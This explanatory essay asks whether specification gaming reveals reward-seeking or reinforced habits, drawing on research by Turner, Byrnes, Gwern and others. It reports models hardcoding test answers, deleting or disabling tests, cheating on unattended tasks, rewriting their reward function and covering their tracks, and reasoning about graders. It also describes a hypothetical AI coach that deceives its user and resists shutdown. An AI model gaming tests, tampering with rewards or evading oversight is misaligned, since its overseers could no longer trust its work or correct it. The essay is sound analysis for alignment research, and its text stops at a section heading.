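# Can specification gaming show whether an AI system seeks reward or has only learned rewarded habits?

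## What is specification gaming, and what are the two explanations of it?

Specification gaming happens when an AI system satisfies the literal terms of its scoring rules but not the intent of the people who wrote them. For example, a program meant to sort any list of numbers may only store the correct answers for the few lists its developers use to test it. Systems trained by reinforcement learning often do this, and researchers disagree about what it reveals. Some think the system has learned to seek a high score, while others think it is repeating behaviour that high scores reinforced during training, without seeking the score itself.

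### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. The system has a policy, the learned rule that turns what it observes into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The policy might move a robot arm, steer a boat in a video game or write a computer program. A grader then gives the result a score, called the reward. The grader may be a line of code that reads off a game's points, a set of tests that run the program, or a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. A training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's numbers, making actions from high-scoring attempts more likely in similar situations and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. After many rounds, the policy usually scores well.

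The policy never has to observe the number during this process, because the algorithm changes the network and the changed network goes on to the next task. A policy that scores well may therefore have an internal representation of scores and use it, or it may have no such representation. The training procedure alone does not settle which.

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge body of writing, which gives them most of their general knowledge, including some knowledge of software tests, exams and reinforcement learning itself. In reinforcement learning, developers then set them tasks, many of them mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the attempts that pass. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of openly available models from before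 and after training largely of this kind. In every pair the later model gamed its specifications more often, by between 32% and 170%, and the increase was far larger on coding tasks than on other tasks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning produces much of the gaming, but it doesn't show how. The models may have practised similar exploits in training, or they may have generalized from honest problem-solving.

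### Behaviour, specification and the missing motive

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most later work uses this definition. The group, at the AI company DeepMind, had collected around 60 examples.

In one case, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the robot for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the robot was not touching the block. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is fairly difficult, the robot collected the reward by flipping the block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards.

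OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a policy with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the trained policy found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

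Neither example shows why the system acted as it did. The definition covers what the system did, what the specification literally required and what the designers intended, but not the system's own aims, if it has any. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines hackable rewards without reference to what the agent wants. Under its definition, two reward functions are hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected score on the first and lowers it on the second.

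Krakovna and her colleagues go further and trace gaming to a mistake in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They compare the flipped block to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its Go match against Lee Sedol. People had foreseen neither solution, but Move 37 was welcome because the designers wanted to win at Go, while nobody wanted an upside-down block. They place such cases on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. Whether something counts as specification gaming therefore depends partly on what the designers wanted.

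Descriptions of specification gaming can easily imply a motive. In its account of the boat, OpenAI describes an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals", which sounds like a preference. But a policy that had only learned to steer left at a certain spot in the lagoon would have taken the same path.

### A habit, or a belief about the grader

Coding models are a better example, because they plausibly have the concept of a grader. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function and supplies some tests. The model fails to find a general solution, so it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The function passes the tests but is useless for any other input. Programmers call this hardcoding or special-casing.

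Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model sometimes gamed coding tests by returning the expected values directly, usually after several failed attempts at a general solution. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation by giving models coding problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program could not pass every test. In a more elaborate case from *SysAdmin* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini could not compile the database program SQLite, so it read the test file and built a fake program that gave the outputs the tests required.

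On the first explanation, the model hardcodes out of reinforced habit. During training, it returned the expected values, the tests passed, and the reward made it more likely to do the same the next time it met failing tests with visible answers. After enough repetitions, the model routinely hardcodes in such situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a model always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests and never reasons about how its work is scored.

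The second explanation is reward-seeking, in which the model has some idea of what the grader rewards and acts on it. It believes the tests determine its score, works out that hardcoded answers will pass them, and writes the code for that reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, counts a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward process and acts on its beliefs about it. This includes a model that values the grader's approval for itself and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining that would change its other goals.

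Knowing that training rewarded the exploit does not show which explanation is correct. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic has attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing at least partly to reinforcement learning that rewarded special-casing. That history fits a learned habit very naturally, but it also fits a model that learned from the same successes that it helps to work out what will pass the tests.

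The explanations predict different conduct once something about the grader changes. Imagine that the developers replace the tests, as the source of the score, with an engineer who reads the code and fails anything hardcoded, and that the model knows this before it starts. A reward-seeking model should try to write the general function at once. A model with a reinforced habit should carry on hardcoding until further training weakens the habit, because the cues that set it off are all still there. (In this case the reward-seeker is the better behaved of the two.)

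If there is no grader at all, the habit should persist wherever the task looks enough like training. The reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was tracking is now undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intend. If it sought approval only as a means to something else, it no longer has a reason to do what the grader rewarded.

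The clearest way to distinguish the two explanations is to change only what the model believes about the grader, while keeping the task, the tests and the real grader the same. If the model is convinced that the grader rewards honest admissions of failure, it should admit failure more often if it seeks reward, even if the belief is false. Its behavior should not change if it comes from a habit that doesn't depend on beliefs about graders.

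Real models probably won't fit neatly into either category. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as something a model may do in some situations but not others. A model might follow simple rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Another model might aim to make tests pass, and plan carefully to do so, without any view about scores. Its behaviour still counts as a reinforced habit if training instilled it and it wouldn't change when the model learned that the tests no longer determine the score. In everyday coding work, the model is trying to pass the tests, which are also the grader as far as it can tell, so a hardcoded solution that passes can't distinguish this model from a reward-seeker.

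The distinction affects what developers should do next. They may be able to remove a habit by repairing the tests and penalising hardcoding, but the same correction might teach a reward-seeker only that hardcoding no longer earns reward in this setting. A reward-seeker could also do well on alignment tests, since those are graded too. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that shares their intentions.

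### The dispute over Turner's claim

The argument over which explanation to expect is older than the coding exploits. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many people took this to mean that a sufficiently capable trained system would want reward. Alignment researcher Alex Turner disagreed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that trained agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value" their reward signal.

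Turner reasons from what reward does, using the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby and that the company will be fun. A thought such as "this will activate my reward circuitry" gains strength only if the person was having it and it contributed to the outcome, so reward does not create such thoughts automatically. Turner's target was the "reward optimizer", a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task (the pleasure and no pizza) over completing the task without reward. This category is narrower than reward-seeking, since a model can often consult its beliefs about the grader without being willing to make that trade.

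Turner also limited his claim in ways that readers sometimes forgot. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward, and he accepted that some people care strongly about it. A later note restricted the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, without learning a model of the world to plan with.

In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR had searched for suspiciously high scores and then read every run in three groups of tasks by hand. Reading the runs revealed far more cases, because many of the attempts had failed and so had never produced a high score. METR (2026) later detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Many readers concluded that models that hack their rewards this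 much must be seeking reward, and that Turner was wrong.

Turner came close to agreeing, and drafted a post conceding that part of the 2022 essay's predictions had failed. The published reply, on the site TurnTrout, takes a different line. "Reward hacking", it argues, had covered two different things since researchers defined the term in 2016. One is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. The other is optimizing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. The 2022 essay concerned the second, and what people had observed in language models was almost entirely the first. (Usage is loose in another way as well, since some writers keep "reward hacking" for exploits during training and others apply it to finished models.)

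This reply does defeat the quick refutation, because finding loopholes does not disprove a claim about what systems value. But Turner's two categories can overlap. Specification gaming is a kind of behaviour, and optimizing reward for its own sake is partly a motive, so one act of hardcoding could be both. Turner in effect grants this, writing that "different motivations can produce identical behavior" and that nobody yet knows how to test reliably why an AI took a given action. If so, the exploits of 2025 neither refute nor support the 2022 claim.

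Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that a system early in reinforcement learning would not know about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has already learned about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider direct reward optimization more likely, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

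## Why does exploiting a flawed reward not reveal a wish for reward?

Training can find and strengthen an exploit even when nothing inside the trained system represents reward. A very small example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick shows how. The writer Gwern Branwen used it to argue against Turner, though half of it supports Turner.

### The two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two levers, like a slot machine with an extra arm. Pulling left pays a reward of 1 and pulling right pays nothing. Take the simplest possible network, which has no inputs and a single adjustable number, θ, the log-odds of pulling left. When θ is 0, the network pulls left half the time. After each pull, a standard training rule, the policy gradient, changes θ:

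change in θ = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises with θ. For a left pull, this rate is 1 minus the current chance of pulling left. Suppose θ starts at 0, the step size is 1 and the network pulls left. θ then rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the chance of pulling left goes from 50% to 62%. Another left pull raises it to 71%. A right pull changes nothing, because its reward is 0 and the update is multiplied by the reward.

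After enough pulls, the network almost always chooses the left lever. If training then stops and the levers are swapped so that only the right one gives reward, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. Even if training resumes, it recovers slowly. With θ at 4, for instance, it pulls the left lever 98% of the time and learns nothing from those pulls because they give no reward. It tries the right lever only about once in 55 pulls.

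Reward appears only in the training rule, not in the network. If the left lever had given reward only because of a wiring fault, the training updates would have been the same, and the network would have learned to exploit the fault reliably. Training can therefore select for this behavior without the network having reward as a goal.

Gwern's second network is recurrent, so it carries information forward from one step to the next, and it receives its own past rewards as input. Under the same training rule, it can learn to keep track of which lever is rewarded if that lever changes often enough during training. When its weights are then frozen and the levers swapped, it pulls the wrong one a few times (Gwern suggests five) before moving to the other and staying there. This delay makes sense if, for example, the good lever gives a reward half the time, the bad one never does, and the odds are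 20 to 1 against a swap having just happened. Each unrewarded pull doubles the odds of a swap, so after the fifth, a swap is more likely than not.

Until the swap, both networks pull left and collect the same reward, so an observer who saw only those pulls could not tell the networks apart.

This is the basis of Gwern's objection to Turner, whose claim covers only training methods that don't use a model of the world. Gwern replies that such a method can still produce a network that builds its own model and pursues reward within it, so we can't tell what a network has learned from the simplicity of its training rule. The network could do better with an extra input naming the lever that gives reward. It would learn to read the label and switch levers without a single failure. Language models are closer to the network with the label than to the one without it. Their input doesn't usually include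 the reward as a number, but it does include the instructions and often the tests.

The objection defeats any argument that infers a trained system's motives directly from its training method. It is less effective against Turner's claim about reward optimizers, the systems that would take reward without completing the task. In the bandit, pulling the rewarded lever is the task, so the recurrent network never has to choose between reward and the task. Gwern also points out that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, it could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches. Behaviour can therefore respond to reward without much of a plan to get it.

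Designs produced by evolutionary search can exploit a flawed score without wanting a high one. The search copies and varies candidate designs and keeps those with the highest scores, and collections of specification gaming include many of its products. In the computer scientist Karl Sims's work in the 1990s, simulated creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over, which produced high speed, though they had no concept of fitness. Natural selection did produce animals that can think about fitness, but it did not make fitness their goal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Turner's reply observed that nobody expects evolution to make people want to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes.

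### How much an exploit counts as evidence

An exploit supports reward-seeking over habit only to the extent that a reward-seeker would be more likely to produce it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reward-seeking model would game a certain flawed coding test 95% of the time, and a model with a reinforced habit 90% of the time. Someone who starts out 10% confident that the model seeks reward, and otherwise expects a habit, sees it game the test. Their confidence should become

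(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%.

More examples of the same kind add little evidence. Ten independent exploits with these probabilities would raise the figure to about 16%, and real exploits are not independent, since a model with a habit of hardcoding will keep hardcoding. An observation is more informative when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. If a reward-seeker is 80% likely to stop hardcoding once it learns that the grader has changed, and a model acting from habit is only 5% likely to, then seeing a model stop would raise the same person's estimate from 10% to 64%.

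Nobody knows the real probabilities. The argument works only if a habit would make the exploit nearly as likely as reward-seeking would. That is reasonable when a model hardcodes after training has rewarded it for hardcoding, but less obvious when the exploit is unlike anything the model has done before.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Explanations other than habit and reward-seeking are also possible. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI risk nonprofit, describe several in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions, and ask which patterns lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. In their example, a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a rating from a second model. If reward alone decides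 which patterns survive into the finished system, training favours three kinds of motive equally.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want something that selection would make possible later. For example, a model that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would have a reason to score well now, so that it could have influence after its release. The third possibility is what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a combination of narrower drives that together happen to get the maximum score, such as a drive to make tests pass and another to please the rating model. Some parts of a kludge may be rote behaviour with no goal.

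(They reserve "reward-seeker" for a model that wants reward as an end, which is narrower than Højmark and colleagues' usage.)

All of these would hardcode answers wherever that increased reward. A model that wanted only what its developers intended would refuse to satisfy a mistaken test, and would score lower as a result. An exploit is therefore evidence that training has not instilled exactly the intended motive, but it doesn't show which of the other motives the model has. Even the evidence against the intended motive is inconclusive because, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, training might leave the model's good intentions intact and teach it, wrongly, that developers want hardcoded answers.

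A motive can also do well in training merely because its goal shares a cause with reward. Suppose a model seeks a high number in the log file where developers record its scores. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number, the model looks like one that seeks reward. If it could edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it would do so, even though it would gain nothing from the training algorithm and might lose out to rival models.

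If selection can't separate these motives, we have to compare them on other grounds, which don't all favor the same motive. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to represent than a large set of narrow rules, and it works better on unfamiliar tasks. But narrow rules are quick to apply, and developers may use so few kinds of grader that one drive for each is enough. One argument for schemers is that a huge variety of long-term goals would give an AI reason to seek selection. But a schemer also needs reasoning about when to stop seeking selection, which it never uses in training, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that this reasoning might fade, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

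Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some of the exploits that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to what they learned from text. Their framework is useful for listing the motives a model might have, but it gives little help in estimating how likely each one is. They acknowledge that it would predict poorly if motives depend heavily on the order in which a model learns things.

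### Agents that plan

Turner's claim left out agents that plan with a learned model of the world. These agents predict where each action will lead and choose the best result, and reward taught them which results are good. Even so, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that such an agent usually has a goal, but that the goal is usually not to maximize its reward signal.

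Byrnes divides the system into an agent, which understands the world and makes plans, and a "little demon", which edits the agent's desires without understanding anything. In a real system, the demon is only an update rule. It compares how desirable the agent found a situation with the reward that arrived, and adjusts the desires to shrink the difference. If the agent gave a situation 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Agent and demon together tend towards higher reward, but the agent does all the planning, and it acts on its current desires.

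Whether an agent comes to desire its reward signal depends on what the learning system credits for the reward. Byrnes gives several reasons why the credit may go to something other than the signal. If credit goes mostly to events just before an unexpected reward, the signal itself arrives slightly too late to receive it. Byrnes calls another reason "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain neural signals predict it equally well. By then the candy already accounts for the reward, so there is no prediction error left to correct, and the neural signals gain no appeal. Psychologists call the same effect in animal learning "blocking". The learning system may also be biased towards simple sensory features over abstract ideas about the agent's own workings.

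"Finders keepers" is a weaker reason for language models, which already know about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so the concept can receive credit from the beginning. Credit may still go to other concepts, though, and knowing about reward is not the same as wanting it. Byrnes makes this point in *Reward button alignment*, about an agent whose reward comes from a button on the wall. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough to make it want the button pressed. It would need to experience the reward a few times, just as people become addicted by taking a drug and not by reading about it. It should also be able to see someone press the button, so that credit can go to a visible event just before the reward.

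An agent trained this way would want the button pressed, and might do terrible things to get it pressed. It would not necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, although doing so once could make it want to do so again.

The wish for reward comes in degrees. Wireheading means pursuing the reward signal itself instead of the things in the world that normally produce it. Byrnes says an agent has a weak wireheading drive if it wants more reward "other things equal", and a strong one if it wants nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak kind, if any, because learning would credit the signal along with everything else the agent was thinking about. If wanting to feel good is roughly the human version, nearly everyone has the drive, but almost always in its weak form.

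### A ruthless planner with no interest in reward

People often confuse whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the process that rewards it as something it could change. Byrnes separated these two questions in a comment on *Physics of RL* (2026), a mathematical model of when training produces reward-seeking. The example is an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The answers to the two questions give four possible cases.

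| | Treats the reward process as changeable | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Bides its time, seizes its own hardware and sets its reward to infinity | Bides its time, then forces the user to exercise for ever and stops anyone switching it off |
| **Does not plan ahead** | Tampers slightly by chance, earns more reward, and gradually becomes a reliable tamperer | Pressures the user slightly by chance, earns more reward, and gradually becomes a reliable tyrant |

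The planner that treats the reward process as fixed is the most ruthless case of specification gaming. It deceives people and resists shutdown, yet it may care only about heartbeats, sleep and steps, so foresight and ruthlessness are poor evidence of a wish for reward. An agent can even interfere with its own reward without planning to, as the one that drifts into tampering does.

The table does not quite match the distinction between habit and reward-seeking, however. Two coaches could fit the description of a planner that takes its reward process as fixed. One values steps for their own sake. The other has worked out that steps count towards its score, and would never think of altering the scoring. If both are told that the formula now uses blood pressure instead of steps, the first will keep encouraging the user to walk, while the second will turn its attention to blood pressure. Only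 the second seeks reward in the sense of acting on beliefs about the grader. Byrnes's division is good at identifying agents that might tamper with the reward process, but an agent can seek reward without tampering.

### Would a smarter planner want reward?

Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to alignment, took the opposite view from Byrnes in a forum discussion of Gwern's objection. Herd thinks people do optimize for reward but are bad at it. He expects more rational and capable people to pursue future reward more accurately, and thinks the same should be true of any planning AI with a decent way of making decisions.

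The obvious counterexample is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of perfectly rewarding experiences in place of real ones. Most people say they would refuse it. Herd thinks they imagine abandoning their families so vividly, and find the thought so unpleasant, that it outweighs all the pleasure to come. On this account, someone who reasoned more calmly and added up the rewards correctly would accept. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any refusal can be explained as a miscalculation. Some very clear-headed people give up pleasure for things they care about more and never seem to regard it as a mistake. Herd also grants that the answer rests on theory, not experiments, and is unsure how far it applies to wireheading in the AI systems people will actually build.

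What decides between Herd and Byrnes, I would suggest in the plainest terms, is how a planner scores an imagined future.

If the agent judges a possible future by accurately predicting the reward it would receive there, it will rank a future with a hijacked reward signal highest, and Herd is right. If it judges that future by its current desires, it will find few of the things it has learned to value, and Byrnes is right, at least until the agent tries hijacking and its desires change as a result.

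Greater intelligence doesn't obviously push an agent from the second method to the first. Before any tampering, "reward follows the button" and "reward follows the signal in the wire" both fit everything the agent has experienced. An agent can know all about the wire and still care about the button without making a factual error that more intelligence would correct. Which method it uses depends on whether its designers, or its training, connected what it knows about reward to what it wants. Herd's conclusion holds for agents with that connection, and Byrnes's for agents without it.

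Planning alone is weak evidence that a system seeks reward, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows. It searches through future moves for those most likely to win, and winning earns it reward, so in one sense it optimizes reward on every turn. But its search includes only legal moves, and nothing in its model of the game corresponds to interfering with the score, so it never considers doing so.

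Language models are harder to classify. Herd accepts that they count as model-free in Turner's sense, while Gwern believes they model the world and plan with that model even before reinforcement learning. They disagree partly about whether the label describes the training method or the trained system. Habits can also vary in sophistication. In *Steering subsystems*, Herd gives the example of a person who opens the fridge in passing without being hungry. With enough experience, the same kind of learning teaches the person to open it only when hungry. Herd sees no sharp limit to how sophisticated habits can become, so a habit could look much like a plan.

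## Do more inventive exploits, or a model's own words, reveal a reward goal?

AI models sometimes cheat for users who give them no reward, invent tricks that training never rewarded and, very occasionally, rewrite their own reward function. Some also mention reward in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. These behaviors are more informative than another hardcoded test, though much of this evidence has explanations other than reward-seeking.

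### Cheating when nothing gives a reward

In spring 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shared many examples of it lying and cheating, which they called reward hacking. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2019, Byrnes objected that a released model working for a customer receives no reward to hack. METR made the same point about its own evaluations in a footnote to its 2025 report, but still took the cheating as evidence that models had learned to cheat in training.

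Byrnes thought it possible, but unproven, that o3 came to lie and cheat without any exploit ever earning reward. OpenAI might have trained o3 with graders that it could not cheat. Success on hard problems could still have pushed the model towards "ruthless consequentialism", meaning the pursuit of a result by whatever means work, and this could have led to lying and cheating after release. The model would not need to think about graders for this to happen.

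There is some support for this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on responses with honest final answers, and it still cheated more afterwards, perhaps because the reasoning behind those answers had leaned towards cheating. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of o3's own training for OpenAI and observed very little successful reward hacking. But they could count only the hacking they noticed, and other parts of the training may have been different.

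Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Byrnes that Anthropic had traced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing to reward hacking in training, and that OpenAI had suggested something similar about its own models. Byrnes became more sympathetic to that explanation of o3's behavior, but still thought a customer was wrong to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing the tests.

Another commenter, Rauno Arike, proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective, including one in a prompt. Byrnes answered with the example of a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If o3 deletes the tests, it hasn't satisfied even the letter of the request. Arike agreed that deleting tests after a plain request to debug is just a failure to follow instructions, but would call it specification gaming if the customer had asked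 for all the tests to pass. A third commenter, Kei, pointed out that people already use both terms for undesired behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, particularly one that could plausibly have appeared in training. Kei also disliked the term "ruthless consequentialism" because it implies an intention that the model may not have.

Neither explanation easily accounts for o3 deleting the customer's tests. A reward-seeker that knew it had no grader would gain nothing by deleting them. But a reward-seeker acts on what it believes, and o3 may have mistaken the request for a graded exercise. Cheating without reward therefore rules out only a reward-seeker that correctly recognises when no reward is on offer.

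People disagree about how well models can tell when a task is graded. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026) reports using GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day without seeing it cheat, although METR found a lot of cheating by the same model. nostalgebraist suggests that the model behaves differently when a task looks graded. Schoen replied that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding too. Another commenter suspected that supervision matters more than grading, because models behaved well when given frequent instructions, but after hours of unattended work one had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hardcoded the answers to 10 others. Even if nostalgebraist is right, the model could be seeking reward by looking for graders, or it could have learned habits that exam-like tasks trigger.

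Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide more systematic evidence about where the gaming comes from, using eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the model works in customer service and must give each customer a link for rating its performance. It games the setting if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Reasoning training raised the rate of gaming by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Memorised coding tricks would not explain the rise outside coding, though some of the models had also trained on a broader range of tasks. The researchers could not separate the effect of rewarded exploits from the effect of a general style of reasoning, so Byrnes's explanation remains possible.

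They also varied how long the models reasoned. More reasoning might lead a model to reconsider if exploits are instinctive, or produce more exploits if they are deliberate. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. These results are at most weak evidence that the gaming is deliberate.

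### Exploits that training never rewarded

A commenter on Turner's reply argued that o3 optimizes for reward "in some very weak sense". In the commenter's view, o3 sometimes does strange things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as they fit what it treats as solving the task. This can include tampering with the code that runs the tests, so it is closer to reward than to what people intend. But the commenter did not think o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, and expected the drive to solve the task to appear only in certain kinds of coding work.

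New exploits are evidence against the simplest kind of habit. Nostalgebraist imagines a model trained to run code in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) that all had the same flaw. The model might learn the one command that exploits the flaw, and then run it at the start of every session with a real user, where the command does nothing. Such a model could never break out of an unfamiliar sandbox. A model that tries one exploit, sees why it failed and works out another must be adapting its actions to some result.

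However, the model may only be aiming to pass the tests. If it tries to pass them whether or not they determine the score, it is still acting on a reinforced habit, even if every trick is new.

Gaming many unrelated tasks might seem stronger evidence of a reward goal, because a model is unlikely to have a separate habit for each. *Physics of RL* offers a mathematical reason to expect reward-seeking from broad training. In principle, a policy with no idea of reward could get a perfect score by using a lookup table of the best action for every training environment. The paper uses a mathematical model to examine when training would favour reasoning about reward instead.

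The analysis divides attempts at a task into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that rely on local skill, meaning whatever works in that environment. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score. Training makes the kind that earns more reward more common, and the kind the model uses more often also improves faster. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and local skill is slow to catch up, or if it improves much faster. With many environments, practice in one can also help in others.

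A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 attempt in 1,000, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1 until local skill catches up after 30 rounds. The odds grow about 17-fold, so reward-seeking appears in less than 2% of attempts. If training also includes five similar environments, and each passes on half the effect of its own training, the odds are multiplied by 1.1^3.5 (about 1.4) each round. After 30 rounds, reward-seeking appears in about 96% of attempts. This assumes local skill doesn't transfer between environments. If it did, it would catch up sooner.

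In the simulations of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. This result requires that reward-seeking helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skill, and nobody has tested either condition in a real training run. The simulations also assume that every attempt is clearly of one kind or the other, that transfer between environments is additive, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when thinking about it. *Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. It proposes giving small language models a known advantage from reward-seeking, training them on one environment and then on several, and checking whether the predictions hold.

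Commenters raised two further problems. First, reward-seeking may have drawbacks, and if it depends on skill in each environment anyway, a model might do better to improve that skill directly. Second, other abilities, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely without being reward-seeking. Gaming many environments is therefore limited evidence that a model seeks reward. A drive to finish the task by any means would also be useful in almost every environment, so a model that games everything may have that drive and no interest in its score.

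### Tampering with the reward itself

Tampering looks like a much more direct test, because it separates reward from the task. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reported the best-known experiment, which used models that are now several generations old. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward. Training had never rewarded it for changing that function.

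The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of them it also covered its tracks. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner cites the same experiment but gives a lower count, 8 in about 33,000, which is close to the number of cover-ups, and doesn't explain the difference.

Both counts are evidence against the idea that this training produced a reward optimizer. Under Turner's published prediction, a system would qualify as a reward optimizer only if it chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The researchers had made tampering unusually easy to consider by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Still, not every trial was a plain choice between reward and the task, and if the model never thought of editing the function, leaving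 it alone doesn't show that the model rejected the reward.

Rare tampering is much weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general. A reward-seeker may rarely tamper because it treats the reward process as fixed, as Byrnes's health coach might, because it expects developers to punish tampering, or because it finds flattery an easier way to score well. The 45 cases of tampering also don't prove that the model wanted reward. Training had already rewarded it for editing a file that recorded its failures, and the reward function was a similar file.

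Even what counts as tampering can be unclear. One commenter on Turner's reply recalled a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This looks like tampering, but another commenter considered the timer an input to the reward, like a camera, rather than part of the reward mechanism.

### Reasoning that mentions reward

A line such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" in a model's chain of thought does not by itself show whether the model has a reward goal. Turner lists four ways to read such a line. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems often reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward for itself.

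Only the last reading describes what Turner argued against in 2022, but the last two both describe reward-seeking. The second could too, because a model that picks up the idea of chasing reward from stories about AI and then acts on it is still guided by its beliefs about the grader.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya often found this reasoning in o3 during its capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They call it metagaming, meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. In one test, the model considered how to answer a safety board so as to "maximize final reward". As training went on, metagaming became more common on both alignment and capability tests, even in one where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

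If the model were only repeating a pattern from its training text, there would be no obvious reason for the pattern to grow. In one test, the model talked more about being evaluated when a high score would block its release, but not when a low score would. This suggests that its reasoning responded to incentives. But the model also used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety group, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so its mentions of reward may just be loose language.

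The model's reasoning and behaviour did not always change together. In the safety-board test, the model increasingly reasoned about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A stated reason is weak evidence of a motive if it becomes more common while the behaviour stays the same.

### A hint that conflicts with an instruction

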